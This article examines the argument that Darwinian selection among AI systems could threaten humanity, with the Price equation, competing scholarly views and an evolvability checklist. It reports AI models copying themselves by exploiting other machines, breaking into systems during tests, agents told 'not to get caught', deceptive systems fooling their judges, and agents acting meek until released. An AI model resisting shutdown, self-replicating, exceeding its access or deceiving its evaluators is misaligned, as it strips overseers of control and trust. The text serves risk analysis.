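# Rapid adaptation and evolution in AI systems as an existential threat to humanity

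## The argument that evolving AI could threaten humanity

Some biologists and AI researchers argue that artificial intelligence could endanger humanity through Darwinian evolution. A population evolves in this sense when its make-up changes because some variants leave more copies than others. This requires neither DNA nor living cells, and AI systems already exist in many variants, which people copy at very different rates. If the variants that spread best are those that deceive people, resist shutdown or gather resources, such systems could become common without anyone wanting them, and people could permanently lose control of them. Critics answer that AI is more like a breed of dog than a wild animal, because people still decide which systems to copy and which to drop.

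In everyday use, saying that technology is "evolving" makes the claim unclear because it doesn't distinguish adaptation from Darwinian evolution. A system adapts when it learns from its mistakes or when engineers redesign it. Darwinian evolution occurs only when variants in a population leave unequal numbers of copies or successors.

### Models, weights and agents

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on a long list of numbers, called weights. Engineers start with random weights and adjust them automatically through a procedure called training. The program processes an example, a formula measures how far its output was from the target, and an algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, spend the longest part of their training learning to predict the next fragment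 of a text. Further rounds of training reward answers that people, or other models acting as judges, prefer.

Fine-tuning is extra training on a finished model, usually to fit it to a particular job or to change how it responds. It costs far less than the original training, and anyone who has the weights can do it. The weights are a file that can be copied exactly, and some companies publish theirs for anyone to download and alter.

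An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools. A surrounding program gives the model a goal, then repeatedly carries out the action the model picks, such as running code or sending a message, and returns the result until the job is done. Much of what makes agents behave differently lies outside the original weights, in their written instructions (the "prompt"), saved notes, tools, and adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, count all of these among the things an agent can pass on. They suggest that regulators should ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" A lineage is a line of AI systems in which each inherits something from an earlier one. A page of instructions can be enough to start one, even if the weights never change.

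### From Samuel Butler to "evolvable AI"

In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species* was published, the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted in *Darwin Among the Machines* that machines would one day "hold the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) quote him in *The Selfish Machine?* and warn that many of his successors assumed that evolution moves towards ever greater intelligence, with machines as the inevitable next step, although natural selection has no such direction.

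Later warnings often left evolution out. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and Norbert Wiener warned within the decade that people would be unable to stop machines from pursuing their own objectives, according to the Associated Press report *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (ABC News, 2026). The geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy did claim that computers would evolve to succeed humans. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* recounts their conversation and includes the reply that this cannot happen unless computers learn to replicate themselves completely without human intervention, and keep getting better at it.

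Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, gave the argument its modern form. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he began from a standard definition of natural selection, the geneticist Richard Lewontin's three conditions, rather than from the idea of evolution as a ladder of progress. He argued that AI development would meet these conditions and that competition between companies and between armies would drive the selection. Boudry and Friederich wrote their paper largely in answer to him.

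In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels returned to the argument in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Szathmáry had written the standard work on the major transitions in the history of life with John Maynard Smith. The abstract, which The Living Library reprints, defines evolvable AI as systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. Boudry published a critical commentary in the same journal, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered him in July in *Reply to Boudry*.

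### Extinction and permanent loss of control

These writers use "existential threat" to mean either human extinction or a permanent loss of control, in which people survive but can no longer steer their own future or regain the power to do so. Extinction entails a loss of control but not vice versa, and the two outcomes need different evidence.

Hendrycks describes both outcomes but focuses on the milder one, in which humans become "a displaced, second-class species", much as gorillas now depend on human decisions although hardly anyone wishes them harm. He uses a military example to show how extinction could happen. Suppose commanders believe that giving AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them, while holding back means certain defeat by a rival that does not. They might rationally take the gamble, and losing it could wipe out humanity. Szathmáry also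 leaves both outcomes open. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement on the April paper from his institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, he warns that evolvable AI may "replace or at least dominate humans".

AI developers have already lost control of their models temporarily. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, according to ABC News, though people had switched off some of the safeguards in those cases. The companies found and reported the intrusions. An existential threat requires a failure that nobody can reverse, and saying that AI could cause one is a much stronger claim than saying that an AI did something its operators had not asked for.

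### The argument in six steps

Different authors put the weight in different places, but the full argument needs something like the following chain.

1. AI populations evolve. Many systems exist side by side and differ from one another, new ones take over weights, code or data from old ones, and some leave far more successors than others.

2. People do not fully control the selection. Companies and armies choose systems under pressure from rivals, so the system they pick may not be the one they would pick at leisure. Further on, systems might spread with nobody choosing at all.

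3. Selection favours selfish traits. A selfish trait is one that spreads its bearer's information at the expense of others, with or without any intention. Hendrycks imagines one firm that tells its agent never to break the law and a less scrupulous firm that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options. It may seldom use them, but whenever an undetected offence would pay, it does better, and other firms copy what does better.

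4. Change outruns correction. Harmful variants appear and spread faster than people can test for them, notice the damage and withdraw them. Human generations take decades, whereas Hendrycks expects that AI systems could modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour.

5. Some systems come to persist without human help. They obtain computing power, copy themselves onto it and keep running with no person maintaining them. Up to that point people can in principle end a lineage by ceasing to run it.

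6. The result reaches all of humanity. The harm does not stop at one company, one network or one country, and people cannot recover from it.

The six steps are not independent, so it would be a mistake to guess a probability for each and multiply them. Hendrycks expects some steps to make others more likely, because selfish systems are more likely to take control from people, and weaker human control leaves more room for selfish systems. The fifth step may also be unnecessary. In his story, agents become so entangled with power grids, finance and people's private lives that switching them off would be ruinous. Such systems would still depend on human technicians, but they would persist because the technicians could not stop work without causing the same harm.

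### Who accepts which step

The disagreement is narrower than the titles of the papers suggest.

| Step | Hendrycks | Müller and colleagues | Boudry and Friederich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI populations evolve | Yes | Yes under human breeding; open-ended evolution may come soon | Yes, but only by the minimal definition |
| 2. People do not fully control the selection | Yes, because competition constrains their choices | Control still largely holds but is eroding | No, people still decide what to build and release |
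| 3. Selection favours selfish traits | Yes, by default | Yes in open ecosystems; breeding for intelligence also weakens control | Only if selection becomes undirected |
| 4. Change outruns correction | Likely | A serious danger | Boudry expects defenders to keep up |
| 5. Some systems persist without human help | Yes, eventually | Possible, and recent self-copying brings it closer | Possible, through accident or malice |
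| 6. The result reaches all of humanity | Plausible | Plausible | A grave danger to societies; Boudry denies that it would end the world |

All three camps grant that AI development can satisfy the textbook conditions for natural selection. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks makes one of the strongest versions of this claim, writing in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) that today's models already meet them. But this concedes little, because dog breeding also meets the conditions and, according to Hendrycks's own examples, so do car designs and musical genres.

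The main disagreement is over the second step. Hendrycks sees little use in separating human choice from natural selection, since people "in control" mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive. He therefore writes that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". Boudry and Friederich reply that he changes the meaning of the term partway through his argument. He establishes natural selection in the broad sense, which includes breeding, and then draws conclusions about selfishness that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses. This criticism is sound, since breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, and so we can't predict character from the fact of selection alone. Hendrycks's worry remains, however, because a breeder under commercial pressure may well select for traits he would rather not have.

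Müller and his co-authors take a position between the two. Their abstract treats breeding and open competition as different regimes, much as Boudry and Friederich had, and they do not think AI has moved from the first to the second yet. The Brighter Side of News article *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, which summarizes the April paper, gives their reasons: people maintain the systems, deployment policies limit open-ended evolution, and known agents could not fully replicate themselves. By July their tone was more urgent. They cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves, in some cases by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They conceded that this was "not yet a consequence of evolution" but argued that it opens the way to uncontrolled evolution. They also hold that breeding itself is risky, because breeders can test only a complex system's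 outward behavior, and tests may never reveal a rare catastrophic failure.

Boudry and Friederich's optimism is conditional. They agree that we should expect AI systems to develop animal-like drives for dominance and self-preservation if the systems reproduced without supervision and competed for resources over many generations. Writing alone in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry goes further and calls it plausible that some systems will sooner or later escape human control over their reproduction, by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose. In another essay, *What Does AI Want?*, he endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

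Boudry disagrees with the others about the last step. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI systems hunting down the bad ones, and he notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. These precedents are only partly reassuring. Boudry himself mentions an exception, the large Pleistocene animals wiped out by human hunters, who were the more intelligent species. He answers that escaped AI systems would face other AI systems, not just slow and trusting prey, but this helps only if the defending systems stay loyal and strong enough.

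### How this differs from the worry about a single optimiser

For many years the best-known account of AI risk involved a single machine. In the standard illustration, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous in *Superintelligence* (2014), a very capable system has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and takes over the world to do it. The danger comes from the goal its makers trained it to pursue, not from competition within a population of AI systems.

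Hendrycks sets this account beside his own in an appendix. The main contrasts, in condensed form, are these:

| | One badly trained optimiser | An evolving population |
|---|---|---|
| What advanced AI resembles | An optimiser | A form of life |
| Which systems matter | One, in the leading laboratory | Many, acting in the world at once |
| Intention | The AI intends to disempower people | Selfish behaviour, with or without intention |
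| How the harm arrives | A sudden break-out | Gradual erosion, as with an invasive species |
| Why dangerous traits recur | Instrumental convergence | Fitness convergence |
| Imperfect alignment with human aims | Any amount is fatal | Some is inevitable |
| Remedy | One airtight technical solution | Many social and technical measures that lower the risk |

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to keep running, gather resources and gain power, because these help it achieve that goal. Boudry quotes Stuart Russell's slogan for the thesis, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead."

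Fitness convergence, by contrast, concerns the traits that help AI systems spread. A system that is hard to switch off leaves more successors than one that is easy to switch off, whether or not self-preservation serves any goal it has. The two ideas often predict the same behaviour, but not always. An agent that hoards power may leave fewer successors than one that gives some of it up to create other agents like itself, so Hendrycks denies that selfishness in his sense always means power-seeking. He also doubts that the paperclip machine would succeed, since its senseless obsession would be a handicap against rivals without it.

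The left-hand column is Hendrycks's summary, in a severe form, of a position he rejects. One can fear a single misaligned system without believing that the slightest flaw means doom, and one can hold both worries at once. Boudry and Friederich put instrumental convergence outside the scope of their paper, so their case against Hendrycks does not address it. Nor does it address a system that hides hostile aims during training and acts on them later. They remark that it would be small consolation to the victims that such a catastrophe was not Darwinian, if the aims had not built up over generations of selection. Boudry himself finds instrumental convergence weak and speculative, and he thinks natural selection deserves more attention because it is a proven way of producing selfish creatures.

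### Evolution as an analogy for training

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a separate argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that uses evolution only as a comparison. They observe that natural selection "trained" humans to leave descendants, but humans came to want other things, such as sweet food and sex, and once they were clever enough they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Training likewise rewards a model for certain outputs, and the model may develop drives that have little to do with what its makers were rewarding. This argument applies even to a single model trained once, without any copying, variation or competition.

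The AI researcher Quintin Pope had already raised the main objection to earlier versions of the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Evolution acts on genes, which do not contain a person's adult desires. Genes build a brain with some crude reward systems, and the person then learns values over a lifetime of experience that evolution does not act on. Training, by contrast, directly changes the weights that produce the model's behaviour. Pope argues that if training resembles anything in biology, it is that lifetime of learning, so the gap between evolution's "goal" and what humans want is weak evidence of what a trained model will want.

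If Pope's objection succeeds, it removes a reason to expect strange drives in a trained model. But it is irrelevant to whether AI populations evolve. That depends on how the systems differ, what new systems inherit from old ones, and whether the differences affect how many successors each system leaves.

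## How to tell whether a group of AI systems is evolving

Richard Lewontin published three conditions for natural selection in 1970. In the version Boudry and Friederich quote, individuals in a population must differ, their differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. Hendrycks calls these conditions variation, differential fitness and retention. Fitness here means only how many copies or successors a variant leaves compared with its rivals.

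Lewontin's third condition is stricter than Hendrycks's. Hendrycks requires only that each new version have some similarity to the one before, whereas Lewontin's 1970 wording requires successors to inherit success itself. Suppose an agent spreads because its maker advertised it heavily. A rival who copies the agent's instructions gets a very similar agent without the advertising, so the copy spreads no faster than any other agent. The agents differ, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates, but selection can't favor any trait because the agents' traits don't cause the differences in spread.

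The test also applies only to a population, and "all AI systems" may not be one. *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis* explains that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith requires the members of a Darwinian population to affect one another's fitness. Rival coding assistants meet this requirement, because a customer who starts using one often stops using another. A hospital's scheduling program and a game studio's image generator hardly affect each other, unless they compete for the same scarce chips.

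### What AI systems pass on

AI systems have more channels of inheritance than animals do, and several of them need no new training.

| What passes on | How a successor gets it | Where the differences come from |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone copies the file | Further training, or compression for cheaper hardware |
| Fine-tunes and adapters | A developer builds on an altered model, or attaches the add-on weights | Different training data and purposes |
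| Merged models | A developer combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them | The choice of parents and their proportions |
| Prompts | A person or an agent copies the text | Edits to the wording |
| Memories | A new agent starts with an older agent's notes | Each agent's different experience |
| Tool libraries | A new agent loads small programs that earlier agents wrote or used | Additions, repairs and deletions |

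Hendrycks argues that retention does not require copying. For example, an AI may imitate an earlier one, and developers who train a model from scratch still reuse the designs and datasets that worked before. Models also learn from text that earlier models wrote, so behaviors can pass between systems that share no weights.

The best public record of all this is Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and modify. According to *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026), it passed three million models by 2026, and most of them descend from a few large originals. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models. One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 descendants over five generations. Only two of Granite's eighteen direct offspring have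 offspring of their own, which clearly shows the unequal reproduction that Lewontin's second condition requires.

Laufer and his co-authors also found that related models had more in common than models picked at random. But models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. We would expect this if many developers altered a model in the same direction, but not if the changes were random. Over generations, models tended to move from many languages to English only, from restrictive licences to permissive ones, and from long documentation to short.

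The researchers compared each model's descriptive labels and documentation, not its weights or behaviour. They treated this text as the model's DNA, but a licence label has no effect on what a model does when it runs. The Hugging Face data therefore show that models descend from one another, vary and leave very unequal numbers of descendants, but not whether related models also share a tendency to deceive people.

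### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions give a yes or a no. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, shows how much of a change comes from selection and how much from something else. Hendrycks cites it as the formal basis for the three conditions. It can be written like this:

ΔZ = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × d) / W

Here z is the amount of some trait in one individual, and Z is the population's average. The individual's fitness is w, the average fitness is W, and d is the difference between the individual's trait and the average trait of its offspring. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together, and E is the average over all parents.

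The first term, selection, is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term, transmission, measures any tendency of offspring to differ from their parents, whether through copying errors, learning or deliberate redesign. It includes the fitness w because changes to the offspring of prolific parents affect more of the next generation.

Hendrycks describes two kinds of agent, one under strict instructions to obey the law and one under lax instructions not to get caught. Suppose companies start with 80 strict agents and 20 lax ones, then replace each strict agent with one copy and each lax agent with an average of 1.2 copies. After one round, there are 80 strict agents and 24 lax ones, so the lax share has risen from 20 per cent to 23.1 per cent.

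The Price equation gives the same answer. If a lax agent scores 1 and a strict agent scores 0, Z starts at 0.2. The covariance is the average of w × z (0.24) minus the product of the averages of w and z (0.208), which is 0.032. Dividing this by the average fitness, 1.04, gives a rise of 3.1 percentage points. In this first version, lax agents have only lax successors, so the second term is zero and the whole rise comes from selection.

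The ratio of lax to strict agents grows by a factor of 1.2 every round. It starts at one to four and passes one to one in round 8, when the lax share reaches 51.8 per cent. A round is the time it takes one set of agents to replace another. If companies replace their agents once a year, lax agents become the majority in eight years. If agents start new agents every hour, it takes eight hours, and a monthly inspection could miss the whole change.

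### Adding human correction

Now suppose people inspect the new lax agents each round and rewrite some as strict ones. This makes the second term of the Price equation, transmission, negative. If they rewrite 5 per cent of the new lax agents, selection still adds 3.1 percentage points to the lax share in the first round, but transmission subtracts 1.2, so the share rises to 21.9 per cent.

| Lax copies corrected each round | Lax share after one round | Where the lax share ends up |
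|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 100% |
| 5% | 21.9% | 70% |
| 10% | 20.8% | 40% |
| 15% | 19.6% | 10% |
| 20% | 18.5% | 0% |

If people correct 5 per cent of the lax copies in every round, lax agents become a majority in round 14 instead of round 8, and their share eventually levels off at 70 per cent. The trait dies out only if people correct more than 16.7 per cent of the lax copies in every round. A larger advantage raises this threshold. If companies copied lax agents twice as often as strict ones, people would have to correct more than half of the lax copies.

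Rewriting the lax agents that people catch works better than deleting them, because each one becomes a strict agent that can leave strict successors. If people instead delete 5 per cent of the lax copies, lax agents still outbreed strict ones by 1.14 to 1, and their share approaches 100 per cent, compared with 70 per cent under rewriting.

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of how real companies treat real agents. The pattern is standard in biology, where harmful mutations keep reappearing and selection keeps removing them until the two processes balance. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives that balance from the Price equation. In the example, selection instead spreads the harmful trait, and human correction removes it.

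The Price equation can't predict the future, because next year's fitness values may differ from this year's. We also can't tell from a trend alone what part selection played in it. The behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle makes both points in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (2020), using simulations of 1,000 singers whose songs became simpler over twenty generations. In one simulation, singers with simple songs attracted more pupils. In another, pupils chose teachers at random but forgot the difficult passages. In a third, singers with complex songs attracted more pupils, but the pupils forgot so much that songs became simpler anyway. The graphs of the three trends look almost identical, although selection favoured simplicity in the first, had no effect in the second and favoured complexity in the third.

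Lax agents could become more common through evolution, if companies copy them more than strict ones, or through redesign, if each company loosens the instructions of the agent it already has. If the cause is redesign, a regulator could not stop the trend by preventing companies from copying their rivals.

### Tyler Cowen's objection

Hendrycks made his case without a formal model, and the economist Tyler Cowen objected to this in his April 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. Cowen pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models and asked why someone who put the probability of doom above 80 per cent had not built one.

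He wanted any such model to include two things. First, people will copy and recommend the AI systems they like, at least early on, and most people don't want a ruthless assistant any more than a ruthless employee. Second, people can offer AI systems contracts, as employers do with workers whose efforts they can't fully observe. Systems that shirked might still do a fair amount of useful work, and people would stop investing in systems that shirked completely.

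The strict-and-lax example answers only part of this, by showing that the argument is coherent. In the example, a modest advantage is enough to change a population even if no agent wants to spread, and a bad trait can be in the majority despite a little correction. But the figure of 1.2 is an assumption, which Cowen disputes. If customers preferred law-abiding agents, the figure might be 0.9, and the lax share would fall from 20 to 18.4 per cent in the first round without any correction. The example also keeps the advantage fixed, but a few scandals might drive customers away from lax agents as those agents became common. It leaves out contracts too, which would work only on an agent that values what people offer it.

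### Published models of selection among AI systems

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) is the closest thing to the model Cowen asked for three and a half years earlier. In its model, human responses affect which AI systems multiply. Each copy of a system either uses part of its resources to help people or uses all of them to make more copies. The copies in a lineage share weights and servers, so one fault can affect them all at once. People then choose which copies to restore.

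Their first result is that helpfulness spreads only if people direct their support towards the systems that helped. If AI systems make people richer and healthier, and people then buy more AI, this alone gives helpful lineages no advantage, because unhelpful ones share in the extra demand without doing the work of helping.

This support doesn't sustain much helpfulness when it consists only of restoring systems after a fault. Suppose that faults occur in 2 per cent of cycles, a value that Lo and Zhao use in one of their charts, and, for illustration, that helping uses 10 per cent of a copy's resources. Even if people always restore helpful copies and never restore the others, and no lineage can restore itself, their formula gives a best mix of only 20 per cent helpful behaviour (2 divided by 10). The favoured amount falls to zero if people judge correctly less than about 85 per cent of the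 time or, even with perfect judgement, once a lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can.

Rewarding helpful copies in normal times has a much larger effect. If the extra reward makes up for what a copy loses by helping, selection favours helpfulness all the time. When people judge copies with 90 per cent accuracy and helping again reduces a copy's earnings by 10 per cent, the reward has to be at least 12.5 per cent of what a copy normally earns. This supports Cowen's first point, but Lo and Zhao add that the condition may not last. Judging AI systems takes effort, but everyone benefits, including people who make no effort, so careful judging can die out.

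*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes another model, which is closer to the choice between strict and lax agents. In it, an agent must choose between finishing its task and keeping a rule of conduct. Suppose that the environment rewards finishing the task in 80 per cent of generations and keeping the rule in the other 20 per cent, and that only agents that made the rewarded choice leave copies. A lineage that always finishes the task does well until the first generation that rewards keeping the rule, and then it dies out. In the lineage that grows fastest in the long run, 80 per cent of copies finish the task and 20 per cent keep the rule. Each copy makes the rewarded choice only 68 per cent of the time, but some copies always survive.

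So selection can leave a mix of agents that break the rule and agents that follow it. This result depends on the harsh assumption that every agent that makes the wrong choice vanishes at once, and Brennan and his co-authors say that the best split can change when they relax it. They also find that if an agent gives fixed weights to the task and the rule, a valuable enough task outweighs the rule, even where people never reward breaking it.

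In a model by the neuroscientist Harris, AI systems design their successors, but people have complete control over fitness because they decide how much computing power each design gets. Deception can still spread, even though this assumption favours Cowen's argument. If a system gets more computing power by fooling its judges than it would for its real ability alone, selection favours both ability and deception. Letting people copy the systems that please them therefore protects us somewhat less than Cowen hoped, because a system can please people by misleading them. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on a well-defined task rather than by human opinion.

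These three are theoretical models, and their conclusions depend on their assumptions. A fourth study, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026), tests the Price equation on a real language model. Its population is unusual because the individuals are the model's possible answers. Training makes some answers more likely and others less likely, much as selection changes how common variants are.

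In one experiment, researchers trained small models on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded them only for correct answers. Each question came with another person's suggestion, which was right in a fixed fraction of cases for each model, so the correct answer was often the suggested one. Models whose training suggestions were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The Price equation, calculated from the changing probabilities of the answers, closely tracked the growth of this habit.

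The experiment involved only one model, but the same mechanism can work between systems. Companies that copy the most profitable agents will also copy whatever else those agents have in common, including habits that nobody chose and that don't increase profits.

### Why passing the test proves little

Web browsers, an example Hendrycks himself uses, also pass Lewontin's test. Mosaic and Netscape Navigator could show only simple pages. Later browsers added video, tabs and pop-up blockers, and users spread the ones they liked. Internet Explorer lost its users as it failed on more and more websites, and Microsoft now promotes Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Browsers vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates, but people don't consider them an existential threat.

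Hendrycks answers that selection becomes worrying when it acts on agents, which can behave flexibly and affect the world directly. This distinction is reasonable, but it depends on what agents can do, because Lewontin's three conditions alone don't distinguish browsers from wild animals.

Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, in which a population can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Four of these dimensions matter most for AI.

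**Copying fidelity.** Evolution needs copying that is accurate but not perfect. Cells with a nucleus make at most about one error for every ten billion letters of DNA they copy. Computers can copy a file of weights with no errors, but then copying produces no new variants for selection to act on. Most computer viruses multiply without varying, and Boudry and Friederich count them as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution.

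Other channels are much less accurate. When Gilestro trained a series of image generators, each on the output of the one before, the number of kinds of image they could make fell from thirty to one within fifteen generations. Mixing in about 10 per cent real data preserved all thirty. The loss came from chance and from the generators' bias towards their most common images, not from selection. An AI lineage can therefore change a great deal without becoming any better at spreading.

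**Size of change.** Animals mostly change in small steps, so selection can build up a complex trait over many generations. AI developers often replace a whole system at once. Boudry and Friederich argue that such leaps make AI evolution less Darwinian, and Harris agrees that when an AI designs its own successor, the two might have little in common. Hendrycks replies that fast development only produces more versions in less time, and that each version still resembles the last. Both descriptions fit some cases, since a newly designed model is a leap and an edited line in a prompt is a small step.

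**Sharing across lineages.** Most animals inherit only from their parents, but AI developers borrow from anyone. This borrowing may not prevent natural selection, since bacteria swap genes across species and still evolve resistance to antibiotics. Boudry and Friederich mention this gene swapping, but they think natural selection weakens as lineages mix.

The effect of exchanging traits depends on whether they survive intact. Gilestro found that training a model on the average of its parents' outputs cancelled the benefit of having several parents, while combining the parents' strongest contributions preserved it. Some merged language models have outperformed all their parents. Prompts and tools pass between agents whole, so sharing can spread a successful trait faster than inheritance from a single parent.

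**Directedness.** Boudry and Friederich consider this the most important dimension. Mutations in nature arise regardless of what an organism needs, whereas engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. AI systems may one day direct their own changes too. According to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they could also pass on what they have learned, which animals can't do through their genes.

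More direction makes the process less Darwinian, but not slower or safer. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways for a population to adjust to a changed environment. In the first, only selection acts. In the second, individuals also pass on what they learn. In the third, agents produce several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. When learning works well enough, the third way is the fastest and selection alone is the slowest. But if the agents test their variants against the wrong standard, producing more variants leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner, even as their test scores improve.

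On these four dimensions, today's AI systems are much closer to browsers and dog breeds than to wild animals, mainly because people direct so much of the change. But their position can change, and it differs between parts of the same system. The weights of a large model may change a few times a year under close supervision, while the notes and tools of an agent built on it change every day.

### A checklist with five properties

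In July 2026, Rana and Singh proposed a more practical test, in which assessors look for five properties in the whole AI system, including the software around the model. The table applies the test to an ordinary chatbot and to an agent that keeps its memory between jobs and can rent computers through a cloud account it controls.

| Property | Ordinary chatbot | Agent with lasting memory and cloud access |
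|---|---|---|
| It can replicate or start new instances by itself | No; the company's servers open and close sessions | Possibly, if its permissions and budget let it rent a machine and start a copy there |
| It has something lasting to pass on | Mostly through the company, which trains the next version | Yes; a new copy can load its notes, prompts and tools |
| It has a way to vary | Only when the company retrains it or tries out new versions | Yes, whenever it edits its instructions, notes or tools |
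| It faces selection | Yes, through ratings, benchmark scores and sales | Yes, and also through which copies go on receiving work and computing power |
| It can act on the outside world | Very little, apart from its replies and perhaps web searches | Yes, through programs, online services and the cloud account |

Persistence, variation and selection correspond to Lewontin's conditions. Self-replication and outside access affect whether the process could continue without people. The chatbot shows why both sets of criteria are needed. Its successive versions evolve in the minimal sense, because the company keeps the ones customers like and builds on them, but every new version needs a human decision.

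Even if the agent had all five properties, that would not show that it is evolving, because the checklist describes what a system can do, not what has happened in a population. In Continual Harness, a 2026 project that Rana and Singh mention, an agent adapts by improving its own prompt, skills and memory during a single run. Evolution would begin if several such agents diverged and some of their prompts and memories were passed on to more successors than others. The experiments in which AI systems copied themselves are relevant to only one of the five properties.

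An agent's permissions can change the result of an assessment as much as the agent itself. If a person has to approve every computer an agent rents, the agent can't replicate on its own, though its notes and tools may still spread when people copy them. An assessor therefore has to examine each deployment separately, and a model that passed an assessment as a chatbot needs a new one when someone gives it a memory and a cloud account.

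To detect evolution already under way, an assessor would need to know which agents descended from which, what each inherited and how many successors it left. Few of these facts are visible from outside a company. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep such records for prompts, memories, tools, adapters and merged models, and to tie release decisions to fixed thresholds. With these records, an assessor could calculate both terms of the Price equation for a trait such as rule-breaking, and tell whether it was spreading because companies were copying the rule-breakers or because all the companies were loosening the rules.

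## Who does the selecting: people or open competition

Selection can make a population gentler as easily as it can make it more aggressive. It is human-directed when people choose which individuals reproduce, and undirected when nobody chooses. Dogs and wolves share an ancestor, but people killed the dogs that attacked them or kept those dogs from breeding, and nobody did the same with wolves. Boudry and Friederich base their case against Hendrycks on this contrast.

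### Domestic and feral animals

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped that control, but the boundary is not sharp. Most house cats roam unsupervised and choose their own mates, so they are at best partly domesticated.

By this standard, today's AI systems are domesticated. Companies decide which models to train, release and withdraw. GPT-5 did not arise from altered copies of GPT-4 competing in the wild to multiply. Some engineers use genetic algorithms, which generate variants of a program and keep those that score best, but people start and end the run and decide what counts as a good score. Companies also try to weed out models that show signs of deceit or aggression, so, other things being equal, models with these traits should have fewer successors.

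Hendrycks defends dropping the distinction between selection by people and selection by open competition, citing Godfrey-Smith's remark that it has no theoretical importance within biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether a population evolves, but argue that it does affect which traits spread.

They do not conclude that domesticated AI is safe. AI systems that an army bred for killing would still count as domesticated as long as the army controlled their copying. The American Bully XL is a domesticated dog that sometimes endangers its own owner. They also accept that AI would be dangerous if it went feral, and they borrow an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. He imagined an army trying to breed the ultimate soldier by walling in millions of robots and letting the winners use a factory to make more of themselves.

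Writing their article together brought the philosophers Boudry and Friederich closer in how much they worry about AI evolution. According to an essay that grew out of the article, Friederich now worries less about evolution, though still about other AI disasters, while Boudry takes evolution more seriously than he did.

One difficulty for the comparison with dogs is that an intelligent agent might work out what its breeders want and act meek until they release it. Boudry and Friederich reply that only an already selfish agent would do this, so the argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. This reply is inadequate because selection only ever spreads traits that already exist. Mutation introduces new traits in animals, and accidents of training could introduce selfishness in AI. Their better reply is that for selfishness to build up by Darwinian selection, each generation would have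 to be slightly more selfish than the last, and the designers would have to miss it or fail to stop it every time. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that.

### Rivals with less restrained systems

Hendrycks accepts that human choice could be powerful if a single developer built a single AI, free from competition. With many developers, he argues, a company that breeds selfishness out of its agents may only make them less competitive, while others keep building fitter, more selfish agents. People may also try to choose too late. They now depend on the internet too much to shut it down and design a more secure one from scratch, and he expects companies to become just as dependent on some of their agents.

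In the example of strict and lax agents, if more companies showed restraint, so that lax agents started at 10 per cent of the population instead of 20, lax agents would still become the majority, in round 13 instead of round 8. Restraint by most companies therefore delays a lax majority but does not prevent it. Preventing it requires removing the lax agents' advantage, such as through fines that exceed what they earn or customers who refuse to deal with them.

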